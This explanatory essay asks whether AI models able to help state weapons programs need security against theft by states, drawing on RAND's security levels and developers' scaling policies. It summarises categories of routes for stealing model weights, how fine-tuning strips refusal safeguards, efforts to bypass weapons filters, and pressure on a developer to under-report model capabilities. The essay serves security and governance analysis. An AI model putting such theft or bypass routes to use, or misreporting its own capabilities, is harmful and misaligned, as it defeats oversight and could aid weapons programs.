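# Does an AI model that can help state weapons programs need protection against theft by states?

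## Model weights, weapons thresholds and security levels

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep the weights on servers they control and give customers access to the model over the internet. Several of these companies also test whether their models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and they have published capability thresholds beyond which they promise stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds concern help to amateurs. In March 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a threshold for help to national weapons programs. It appears in version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company's voluntary framework of precautions against catastrophe.

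States have a reason to steal an AI model that can help their weapons programs, and some are very good at stealing. Must the developer therefore be able to protect the model's weights from even the most capable governments, and what should happen if no developer can? The company might hold the model back, or go ahead because a less careful rival would otherwise build one first. A government might take over the protection. The requirement might also no longer be useful once other people can build something similar.

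### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

Training is the expensive part of making a model. The American research organization RAND (2024) cited reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. This spending produces a set of files, terabytes in size, that a thief can copy without removing the original.

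Using the copy costs far less. RAND lists only two prerequisites. One is the computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four for every three words). The other is the architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. The largest models still require serious hardware and skilled staff, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the risk of malicious adaptation of the largest open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, mainly with well-resourced actors. A national weapons program is such an actor, so the hardware and staffing requirements that stop a hobbyist offer little protection against it.

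Much of a closed model's protection against misuse comes from the service through which people use it. The developer can check who is opening an account and monitor what customers ask for. Separate filters screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. These protections don't apply to someone who runs the weights on their own machines. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that such filters are trivial to disable for a user who has the model itself, and that nobody can centrally monitor such a model. A thief would not need to disable anything, because the filters and account checks run on the developer's servers.

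Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and because the weights store this behavior, a stolen copy keeps that safeguard. But further training, or fine-tuning, can remove it. According to Casper and colleagues, users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removal onerous. How onerous it would have to be to deter a government laboratory is a separate question.

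A developer also cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the previous version after learning from outside evaluations that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer can do that only with a model it hosts. If it discovers a dangerous ability after someone has stolen the weights, it can fix its own version but not the stolen one.

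Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because researchers have had no stolen ones to study. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts one and arguably two leading models of their time that leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The evidence from published weights still applies fairly directly to stolen ones, since the holder has the same kind of file in both cases. Stolen weights may well be more dangerous, because closed models are on average more capable, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a thief might get one without any of the precautions that a developer takes before a deliberate release. But the thief does not automatically get the training data, code and people needed to build the next model.

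### Help for novices and help for states

Weapons uplift is the improvement a model gives to someone's ability to make weapons, compared with what they could do without it. Its size depends on who the person is and what other resources they have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares what a non-expert planning an attack could do with the model and with public tools alone. Anthropic's threshold for novices, as it stood in May 2025, covered people with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year to work, and compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023. OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021.

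If the baseline year moves forward with the technology, each new model may look like a small step beyond the last one while the absolute danger grows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, gives this as the reason for fixing a year, but adds that a fixed year may in time become too rigid. It also compares the biological thresholds of six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and finds that, with slight variations, each depends on whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. No company had defined "significantly" precisely, so each has to use its own judgment.

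A state-level weapons threshold marks the point at which a model would substantially help a national program that already has expert staff. In May 2025 Anthropic's framework had an explicit threshold of this kind, alongside its novice threshold. Microsoft and OpenAI had related levels for help to experts, but an expert may be a single scientist with a doctorate rather than a national program. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* includes states among the actors in its threat scenarios and distinguishes high-skill from low-skill actors. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors.

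The two thresholds can lie far apart. A clear explanation of a standard laboratory technique may be worth a great deal to a student, and nothing to a team that has used the technique for ten years. To help the team, a model has to supply something it lacks, such as a new design or a much faster process. One would therefore expect a general-purpose model to cross the novice threshold first. (A narrow design tool might do the reverse and help experts while leaving beginners baffled.)

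The Frontier Model Forum cautions, however, that information alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon, because the maker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. This is a reason to discount the help a model gives novices, but it applies less to a state, which can build the laboratory and has better means of getting the materials.

Uplift to states is also harder to measure than uplift to novices. For novices, a developer can recruit volunteers, give half of them the model and the other half a search engine, and compare the results. A developer cannot run that trial on a foreign weapons program, and what such a program already knows is secret. Findings about whether a model has crossed the state-level threshold will therefore probably rest more on expert opinion than findings about novices do.

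### The RAND scale

The yardstick for protection comes from the same RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) drew on the published record and on interviews with 32 experts, among them government security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies. They identified 38 distinct ways of getting at a model's weights and sorted them into nine groups:

- running unauthorized code, for instance through "zero-days", software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about;
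- stealing or guessing the credentials of people with access;
- breaking the access control system itself;
- going around it, for instance by finding a forgotten and less secure copy;
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs in order to copy its abilities;
- reaching data or networks that are hard to access, for instance by picking up the signals that equipment gives off;
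- physical entry, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover;
- compromising suppliers of software, equipment or services;
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired.

Most of the 38 attack routes have worked against real targets. For the rest, the researchers relied on expert judgment or close analogies. A defender has to cover all of them, because one open route can be enough to steal the weights. Strong protection against hackers, for example, does not stop a bribed employee.

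The researchers then defined five classes of attacker, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. They also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each named for the class of attacker it should probably stop.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget, up to | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
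| Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading cyber powers, standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, with state infrastructure and legal cover | $10 million | SL4 |
| Leading cyber powers, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | SL5 |

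The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker classes and security levels, and extends the method from model weights to the research ideas behind them.

The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. Nevo and colleagues estimate that a top cyber power can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. An intelligence service has many targets and will use standard operations against most of them. Whether SL4 is enough for a given model therefore depends on how badly some government wants that model, which a developer can only guess. The phrase "secure against states" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of operation. A company at SL4 could truthfully claim to withstand most foreign intelligence operations and still lose its weights to a service that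 made the theft a top priority.

According to the researchers' feasibility scores, the extra money helps most with attacks that involve buildings, isolated machines and people, rather than ordinary hacking over the internet. With the experts' help, they rated each of the 38 routes for each class of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The imagined victim was an average technology company with ordinary defenses, plus whatever specific defense the attack had to overcome. Standard state operations already score 4 or 5 on exploiting software flaws and 5 on tricking employees into giving up access, so a top-priority operation has little room to do better there. On six other routes, its score is two points higher. Reaching a network with no connection to the internet goes from 2 to 4, and so does an armed break-in. Slipping past physical access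 controls, getting an agent hired, exploiting leverage over the company and obtaining access that the company itself approves all go from 3 to 5.

RAND recommends stronger defenses at each level. Its example system has two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, the weights sit in isolated storage, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so copying out terabytes would take a long time. At SL5, everything except serving customers runs on a completely isolated network, with protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive Top Secret intelligence. When something breaks, security takes priority over restoring service. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

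The definition of SL5, the highest level, is weaker than those of the first four. A system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the relevant attacker, or at least most of that attacker's operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The feasibility scores roughly reflect the middle of these opinions, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Several national security experts told the researchers that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so public cases cannot settle the disagreement.

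State-proof security, protection that would probably defeat even a top-priority attempt by the most capable states, corresponds roughly to SL5. RAND is not the source of the security requirement, the rule that a model past the state-level weapons threshold must have protection against theft by states. Nevo and colleagues left open which models need which level, but said the choice should consider what the model can do, whether its abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable abilities are already available by other means.

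## The case for requiring state-proof security

For a model past the state-level weapons threshold, one can argue for the top of RAND's scale in five steps:

1. The model would substantially help state weapons programs.
2. States want what helps those programs, and some will steal it if they can.
3. Safeguards at the point of use, such as filters and account checks, do not bind whoever holds the weights.
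4. The security of the weights is therefore the only remaining barrier between those states and the model's help.
5. That barrier has to match the strongest attacker with a motive to break it.

The strongest attackers are leading cyber powers running a top-priority operation, so the developer needs state-proof security, roughly RAND's SL5.

The argument is that a model becomes more tempting to steal as it becomes more dangerous. A model that helps only beginners is of little use to a state weapons program, and few beginners could break into a large company to steal it. Once a model can help a professional program, governments have the most to gain from stealing it, and some governments are better at this kind of theft than anyone else.

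The case for requiring developers to provide state-proof security depends both on the facts and on a judgment that the harm is grave enough to justify the cost and delay. The harm is probably grave enough if a model could help a state design a new pandemic pathogen. It might not be if the model would save an existing chemical weapons program a few months, although some evaluators would call both kinds of help "substantial".

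### What each premise needs in order to hold

The model helps a weapons program (premise 1) only if the program could not get the same result about as quickly by other means. The fixed baselines that developers use for novices are a poor guide to this, because a government considering theft will compare the model with whatever it can download or build today. A model could be far ahead of anything from 2023 and still offer little more than the best free model, in which case a weapons program would have little reason to steal it.

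A state can also improve a model it steals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed to testing models without their safety training and with some fine-tuning, since a thief could remove that training and fine-tune the model too. It also left a safety margin in case someone stole a model in the months after testing and improved it past a capability threshold, though it conceded that this was very difficult to estimate. But it considered only techniques available to a moderately resourced group without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. A government laboratory may have both, so a weapons program with its own classified data could improve a model past the threshold even if the model had tested below it.

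Two techniques could make premise 1 false. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, and unlearning uses further training to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. If either worked, and a thief could not restore the knowledge, the stolen model would be useless for weapons and the rest of the argument would not apply to it.

Premise 2, that states will try to steal such a model, holds if even one state has the skill and the will. That state doesn't have to be seeking weapons, because a government that steals a model to help its own industry also gets the model's ability to help with weapons. If general advantage is the usual motive, however, states would go after leading models well before those models could help with weapons, and developers would need strong security for all of them. Someone who rejects premise 2 because states mostly want general advantage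 may therefore end up wanting more protection.

Premise 3, that safeguards at the point of use do not constrain a thief, is the best supported of the five. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its first model under the stricter ASL-3 protections, it explained that compromised weights "could allow users to access our models without deployment protections". The premise would be false only if a developer could build a safeguard into the weights that a state could not train away, or make the files unusable on anyone else's hardware. Casper and colleagues' findings on fine-tuning are evidence against the first possibility.

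Most of the disagreement concerns premise 4, that weight security is the only remaining barrier. The premise is false if the state can get the same help another way, and critics suggest several. A rival developer may have built a comparable model and guarded it less carefully, in which case one company's security would not keep that help from the state. (Under Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.) Open-weight developers may catch up and publish something just as useful. The state may train its own model, or distill the original by training on its answers. Some of these objections may apply only after a delay. If the premise is true when a model comes out but false eighteen months later, the requirement is worth meeting only for those eighteen months.

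The state could also use the developer's service through a front company, with a team that specializes in getting around the filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a plan for an internal method of finding weaknesses in the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method was meant to match or exceed the combined abilities of the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had completed this goal of stronger internal testing. It hoped eventually to stay ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams" working to bypass its safeguards. If a state can get past the filters, protecting the weights blocks only one of its two ways to use the model.

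Still, stealing a model's weights gives a state more than a customer account does. A customer gets answers one at a time while the developer monitors the account and can close it. A state that has the weights can use the model permanently, without limits or monitoring, and can retrain it on secret data. Premise 4 therefore survives most of these objections in the weaker form that weight security is the only barrier to that kind of use. How much this matters depends on whether a weapons program needs a few good answers or continuous research work from the model.

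The premise is also more plausible for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* points out that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialized equipment as well as classified expertise. A state without enriched uranium would still have to get past export controls and inspections to obtain it, even after stealing a model. A state seeking biological weapons would face fewer such obstacles.

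The strongest attacker (premise 5) matters only if it has a motive to steal the model. A state with an excellent intelligence service may already have a weapons program so advanced that the model would add nothing, and the states that would gain a great deal may be less capable thieves. In that case, the developer needs to defend against the most capable thief among the states that would gain. It needs to defend against the leading cyber powers only if they would also gain, want the model for other reasons, or might pass a copy on. Even a state with no use for the weapons knowledge would, by stealing the model, create a second copy that others could steal and whose security the developer couldn't control.

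People can accept all five premises and still disagree about who should act on the argument. Those who doubt that any company can keep out a top-tier state dispute only whether a developer can meet the requirement. Others want the developer to stop, a government to take over the protection, or the law to make such models secret.

### Anthropic's threshold for state programs

The two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic issued in 2025 contain the clearest written case for the requirement, although the argument is spread across different parts of the text. The policy paired capability thresholds with AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which are numbered sets of precautions. Each standard included deployment measures against misuse by users and security measures against theft of the model's weights. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models operated under ASL-2, whose security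 measures were meant to stop most opportunistic attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), effective March 31, added a threshold called CBRN-4. A model would reach it by substantially improving the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", for example by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Under the policy's narrower working definition, the model would have to enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The policy had no corresponding definition for chemical, radiological or nuclear work.

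The policy was much less definite about safeguards. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 deployment and security standards, and planned to explain what those involved in a future update. It also promised to describe the safeguards for every threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Anthropic never publicly explained what ASL-4 would contain. Its list of versions goes directly from 2.2 to the complete rewrite of February 2026.

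The best clue is the same table's row for AI R&D-5, a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development by packing roughly two years of progress into one. Anthropic wrote that this threshold required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which it said would protect against weight theft by "state-level adversaries", and that a higher standard might prove necessary. For weapons, the company expected ASL-4 but did not firmly require it, and it did not mention a higher standard.

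Together, the two rows link help to state weapons programs with protection against theft by states, but they don't establish a need for state-proof security. If Anthropic thought that AI R&D-5 might need something stronger than ASL-4, it probably didn't regard ASL-4 as proof against every state operation. "State-level adversaries" could refer to standard state operations (SL4) or to top-priority ones (SL5), so the case for requiring SL5 needs support from outside the policy.

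Anthropic's rules for ASL-3, its standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons, give a reason for linking weapons help with theft protection. The security rules covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programs that targeted many organizations. They didn't cover state programs that singled out Anthropic, or around ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic left these attackers out because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". It therefore chose which attackers to defend against based on whom the model would make more dangerous. That reason for excluding states no longer applies once a model does make a state program more dangerous.

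The same rule makes the strict requirement harder to justify. If the developer has to keep out only those whom the model would make more dangerous, a great power that already has a world-class bioweapons team may not count, because a model that raises junior biologists to that level would help its scientists little. The main beneficiaries would be states with middling programs, which may not be able to mount the billion-dollar operation that defines RAND's highest class of attacker. Some of them may still be good at hacking, and a powerful ally could steal the model for them. Whether CBRN-4 calls for SL5 or only SL4 depends largely on how likely one thinks such a theft is. The case for SL5 would be much more straightforward for a model well beyond CBRN-4, which could give even the best programs new knowledge.

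Even ASL-3 took considerable work. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and preliminary limits on how fast data could leave its secure systems. It expected the standard to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security and related tasks. The policy also set out, for ASL-3 but not for ASL-4, what Anthropic would do if it could not meet the standard. If interim measures failed too, it would delete the weights and would not train models of comparable or greater capability until it had the security in place.

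Version 2.2 followed on May 14 and narrowed ASL-3's coverage of insiders. The March version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The May version counted employees as "sophisticated" insiders, and excluded them, if they had standing access to systems that handle the weights or could request temporary access. ASL-3 still covered other employees, but it no longer required protection against those best placed to copy the weights.

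Anthropic justified the change by arguing that its main concern about novices was large numbers of them using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, so the few employees who might be able to steal the weights made little difference. This is reasonable for novices, because the danger grows with the number of users, but not for a state program, where one copy in one laboratory does the damage. Getting an agent hired is also one of the routes on which RAND gave top-priority state operations its highest score. A real ASL-4 standard would have had to cover the insiders that version 2.2 excluded, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its insider protections as it prepared for higher levels.

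### Which security other developers attach to weapons thresholds

No other leading developer has required that a model able to help a state weapons program be protected against theft by states. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use in September 2026, sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical abilities. Google revised its framework that same month, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). In February 2025, Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, the predecessor of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*. Anthropic dropped CBRN-4 in the 2026 rewrite and now has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

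| Developer | Whom the model would have to help | Security attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | CBRN-3: people with basic technical backgrounds | ASL-3, mainly against non-state attackers |
| | CBRN-4: moderately resourced state programs | ASL-4 expected, never specified |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | High: novices making known threats | A list of controls, with no class of attacker |
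| | Critical: experts developing novel threats, or a model that can make a threat without human help | Halt development until the company has specified the controls |
| Google, revised September 2026 | People with limited expertise, in the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 comparison | Level "2+", according to Rijo |
| Microsoft (2025) | High: people with limited expertise | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
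| | Critical: experts | The company's highest level, which it said needed further work |
| Meta | Low-skill and high-skill actors, with states among them in version 2 | In the 2025 version, protection against theft as far as feasible and commercially practicable |

CBRN-4 is the only threshold defined by help to a state program. Meta includes states in its threat scenarios, but that is not a promise to keep them from getting the weights. OpenAI describes the danger at its High level as terrorism by non-state actors. Its entry on nuclear and radiological weapons comes closest to covering a state program, since it includes help to someone who is secretly developing a nuclear threat. But this is only a "research category" with no threshold. OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards there in consultation with the US government, partly because so much of the information is classified. It has since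 added that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which may partly explain why companies have avoided state-level thresholds.

OpenAI's security controls for the High level include layered defenses, strict limits on access, checks on suppliers, staff on call around the clock, and outside audits. These are sensible measures, but the company does not state which attackers they are meant to stop, so an outsider cannot place them on RAND's scale.

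The rule for the Critical level is stricter. OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, whereas Anthropic named the ASL-4 standard without defining it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies should decide in advance what level of protection a given capability triggers, and should commit to pausing if they cannot provide it. By that standard, CBRN-4 was incomplete because it specified the capability but not the protection. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't describe the protection either, but it does require development to stop until the company has specified it.

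OpenAI has had to apply a Critical threshold once, for cyberattacks rather than weapons. In early August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published later that month, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI required the strictest security for work on Astra, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until they could meet the new requirement, while others continued. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

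The episode is evidence that a leading company will accept real delays for the sake of security, but weaker evidence that it would do so to stop spies. OpenAI was responding partly to an incident that involved its own systems and the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the measures it described limit what a model can reach, for example by isolating the code that models write and cutting risky work off from the internet. Such isolation also makes theft harder, but OpenAI did not claim that it would keep out a foreign intelligence service. The company said it would revise its framework, and at the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that it was still working on a way to codify its new practices.

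Google's level is easier to judge because it has a number. Its September revision applied level "2+" to CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation, and added lower "tracked" levels that serve as early warnings. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed that model's CBRN abilities against both the critical and the tracked level. If "2+" follows RAND's numbering, as the levels in Google's earlier frameworks did, it means somewhat more than SL2, far below what is needed to stop even a routine state operation. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the threshold concerns people with limited expertise. By the reasoning Anthropic applied to ASL-3, a model that adds nothing to a state's weapons program does not need protection from that state. The gap would matter if a Google model started to help expert teams and the company had no higher CBRN level to trigger stronger security.

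Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers caution that documents may not reflect practice, and companies may protect their weights better than they promise to. They have good reasons to keep the details of their defenses secret, and Google, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, has more experience with state hackers than most. But many companies qualified their most important promises with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and several measured their own risk against what competitors were doing. With such wording, a company can wait until its model is useful to a state's weapons program before deciding how hard to defend the model against that state.

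## The case against binding one developer alone

A developer can agree that a model past the state-level weapons threshold needs protection against states, and still refuse to promise that protection regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic took this position in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy that had contained CBRN-4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without any, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

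On this view, the security requirement is right for the industry and wrong as a promise by one company.

### From state programs to novel weapons

Until February, Anthropic had pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge and listed two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to follow the first set whatever other companies do. The second is what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone.

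A threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons replaced CBRN-4. Anthropic reworded the new threshold in May 2026 and kept that wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model would have to help | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
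| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical and biological, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | Chemical and biological, with potential damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Security recommended for the industry | No separate recommendation | Roughly SL4 | Roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic's own plan | ASL-4 expected, never specified | At least ASL-3 | At least ASL-3 |

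A state program could still count as a "well-resourced team" under the current wording. But Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which is small by government standards. A great power that already employs several of the specialists in question would gain less from such a model than a state that has none.

Anthropic's weapons thresholds no longer cover radiological or nuclear weapons, so a model that greatly sped up a state's nuclear program would not cross any of them. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, note that Anthropic did not explain the change and suggest that it may have come to think these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

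For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that neither its product nor the theft of its model weights would significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of governance. Even this industry-wide recommendation is therefore below the level needed to prevent theft by states, which is roughly SL5.

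Under the policy's threshold for models that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic does recommend protection even against users and thieves backed by top-tier states, though it again names SL4 as the likely level. It gives weapons development as an example of research that would be dangerous to automate, but for now it tests only for the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's own plan for the novel-weapons threshold is much more modest. The company will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. ASL-3 was not designed to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, which are the most important attackers here. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its industry recommendation for the lower threshold, which concerns help to people with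 basic training, but it doesn't say this about novel weapons. In his newsletter essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the omission to mean that the company doesn't expect to meet its recommendation for them.

The four revisions between April and July did not change this division. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause where the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments. Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the newest version on December 2, 2026.

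### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, published a long defense of it on the day it came out. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives his own views rather than the company's.

His first reason is that there was too little time. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once a model reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in that time except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, such as by offering models only in very limited settings.

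He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic alone to slow down in this way. It might make sense if everyone else slowed down too, but he did not believe they would. He also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but neither dares to go first. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and would not follow its example.

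Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alert others to the danger, because there is a wide gap between the point where a company can no longer show that its models are safe and the point where it can convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic described the same problem in its announcement of version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing in this gap would look deluded to most people and help its competitors raise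 money.

His second reason is that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. A finding that a model had crossed CBRN-4 would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, which would have badly hurt the company and, he thought, done little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. The worry is serious for a state-level threshold, because judging whether a model has crossed it depends largely on expert opinion, and a strong wish for one answer can then decide the result without anyone lying.

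Karnofsky also thought that an unreachable goal wastes effort. Preparing for ASL-4 seemed to offer two choices, ambitious projects that would probably fail or gradual improvements in the hope that the deadline would not come soon. Even ASL-3 had focused a lot of attention on a few measures for guarding the weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. He worried that this took attention away from duller work that protects against many kinds of attack. He now prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, which Anthropic publishes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap without promising to stop if it misses them.

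The argument from time depends mainly on Karnofsky's own judgment. Both he and Anthropic's announcement quote RAND's statement that SL5 is not currently possible, but Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, and RAND did not say the same about SL4, on which its experts disagreed. The quotation therefore supports giving up on state-proof security, but it doesn't show that a company could not have promised SL4.

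The argument from honesty has a different weakness, which is that it applies equally to a law binding every developer. Any threshold with serious consequences puts pressure on the people who measure it, whichever company they work for. One remedy is to let outsiders do the measuring. Mowshowitz relays a sharper version of the point from another commentator, that voluntary self-governance has failed if a company does not trust itself to measure honestly the abilities that might trigger a pause. Anthropic has since moved some way toward the remedy. Its chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. The more these evaluators can judge independently whether a model has crossed a threshold, the less the risk of distortion counts against attaching serious consequences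 to it, though the shortage of time would remain.

### How much one company's security adds

A simple calculation shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose that five developers hold comparable models, and that each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to a state within two years. These figures are purely illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the thefts are independent of one another. If each developer *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of losing its weights, the chance that at least one of the five does is

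1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

If every *p* is 10 percent, the chance that all five developers keep their weights safe is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and the chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. If one developer spends heavily on security and cuts its own risk to 1 percent, the chance that all five keep their weights safe rises to 0.99 × 0.9⁴, or 65 percent. The chance of at least one theft falls only to 35 percent, because the state needs just one copy and the other four developers are still easier targets.

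| Situation | Chance of at least one theft | After one developer cuts its risk from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Five comparable models, the other four developers at 10% | 41% | 35% |
| Five comparable models, the other four already at 1% | 14% | 5% |
| One developer far ahead, with no comparable model elsewhere | 10% | 1% |

A developer's security improvements reduce the total risk more if its rivals have already made the same improvements. The last of five developers to improve its security lowers the total risk by about nine points, rather than the six it would achieve by acting alone, and removes almost two thirds of the risk that remained. This is a reason for a developer to say that it will act if its rivals do.

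The result changes most when one developer is far ahead. A state then has only one place to steal the capability from, so that developer's security reduces the total risk tenfold. Leads are usually temporary, but security is valuable even during a short one. If the other four developers catch up after a year, and the risk of theft is spread evenly over time, the leader's precautions still cut the chance of a theft during that year from about 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

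Real thefts would not be independent. Several developers may use the same supplier, and one flaw in its software could expose them all. In the extreme case, where a single operation succeeds against everyone or no one, the total risk is 10 percent and one developer's better security doesn't change it. An intelligence service that fails at a well-defended company may also move its people to the next one, which would make the benefit smaller than six points.

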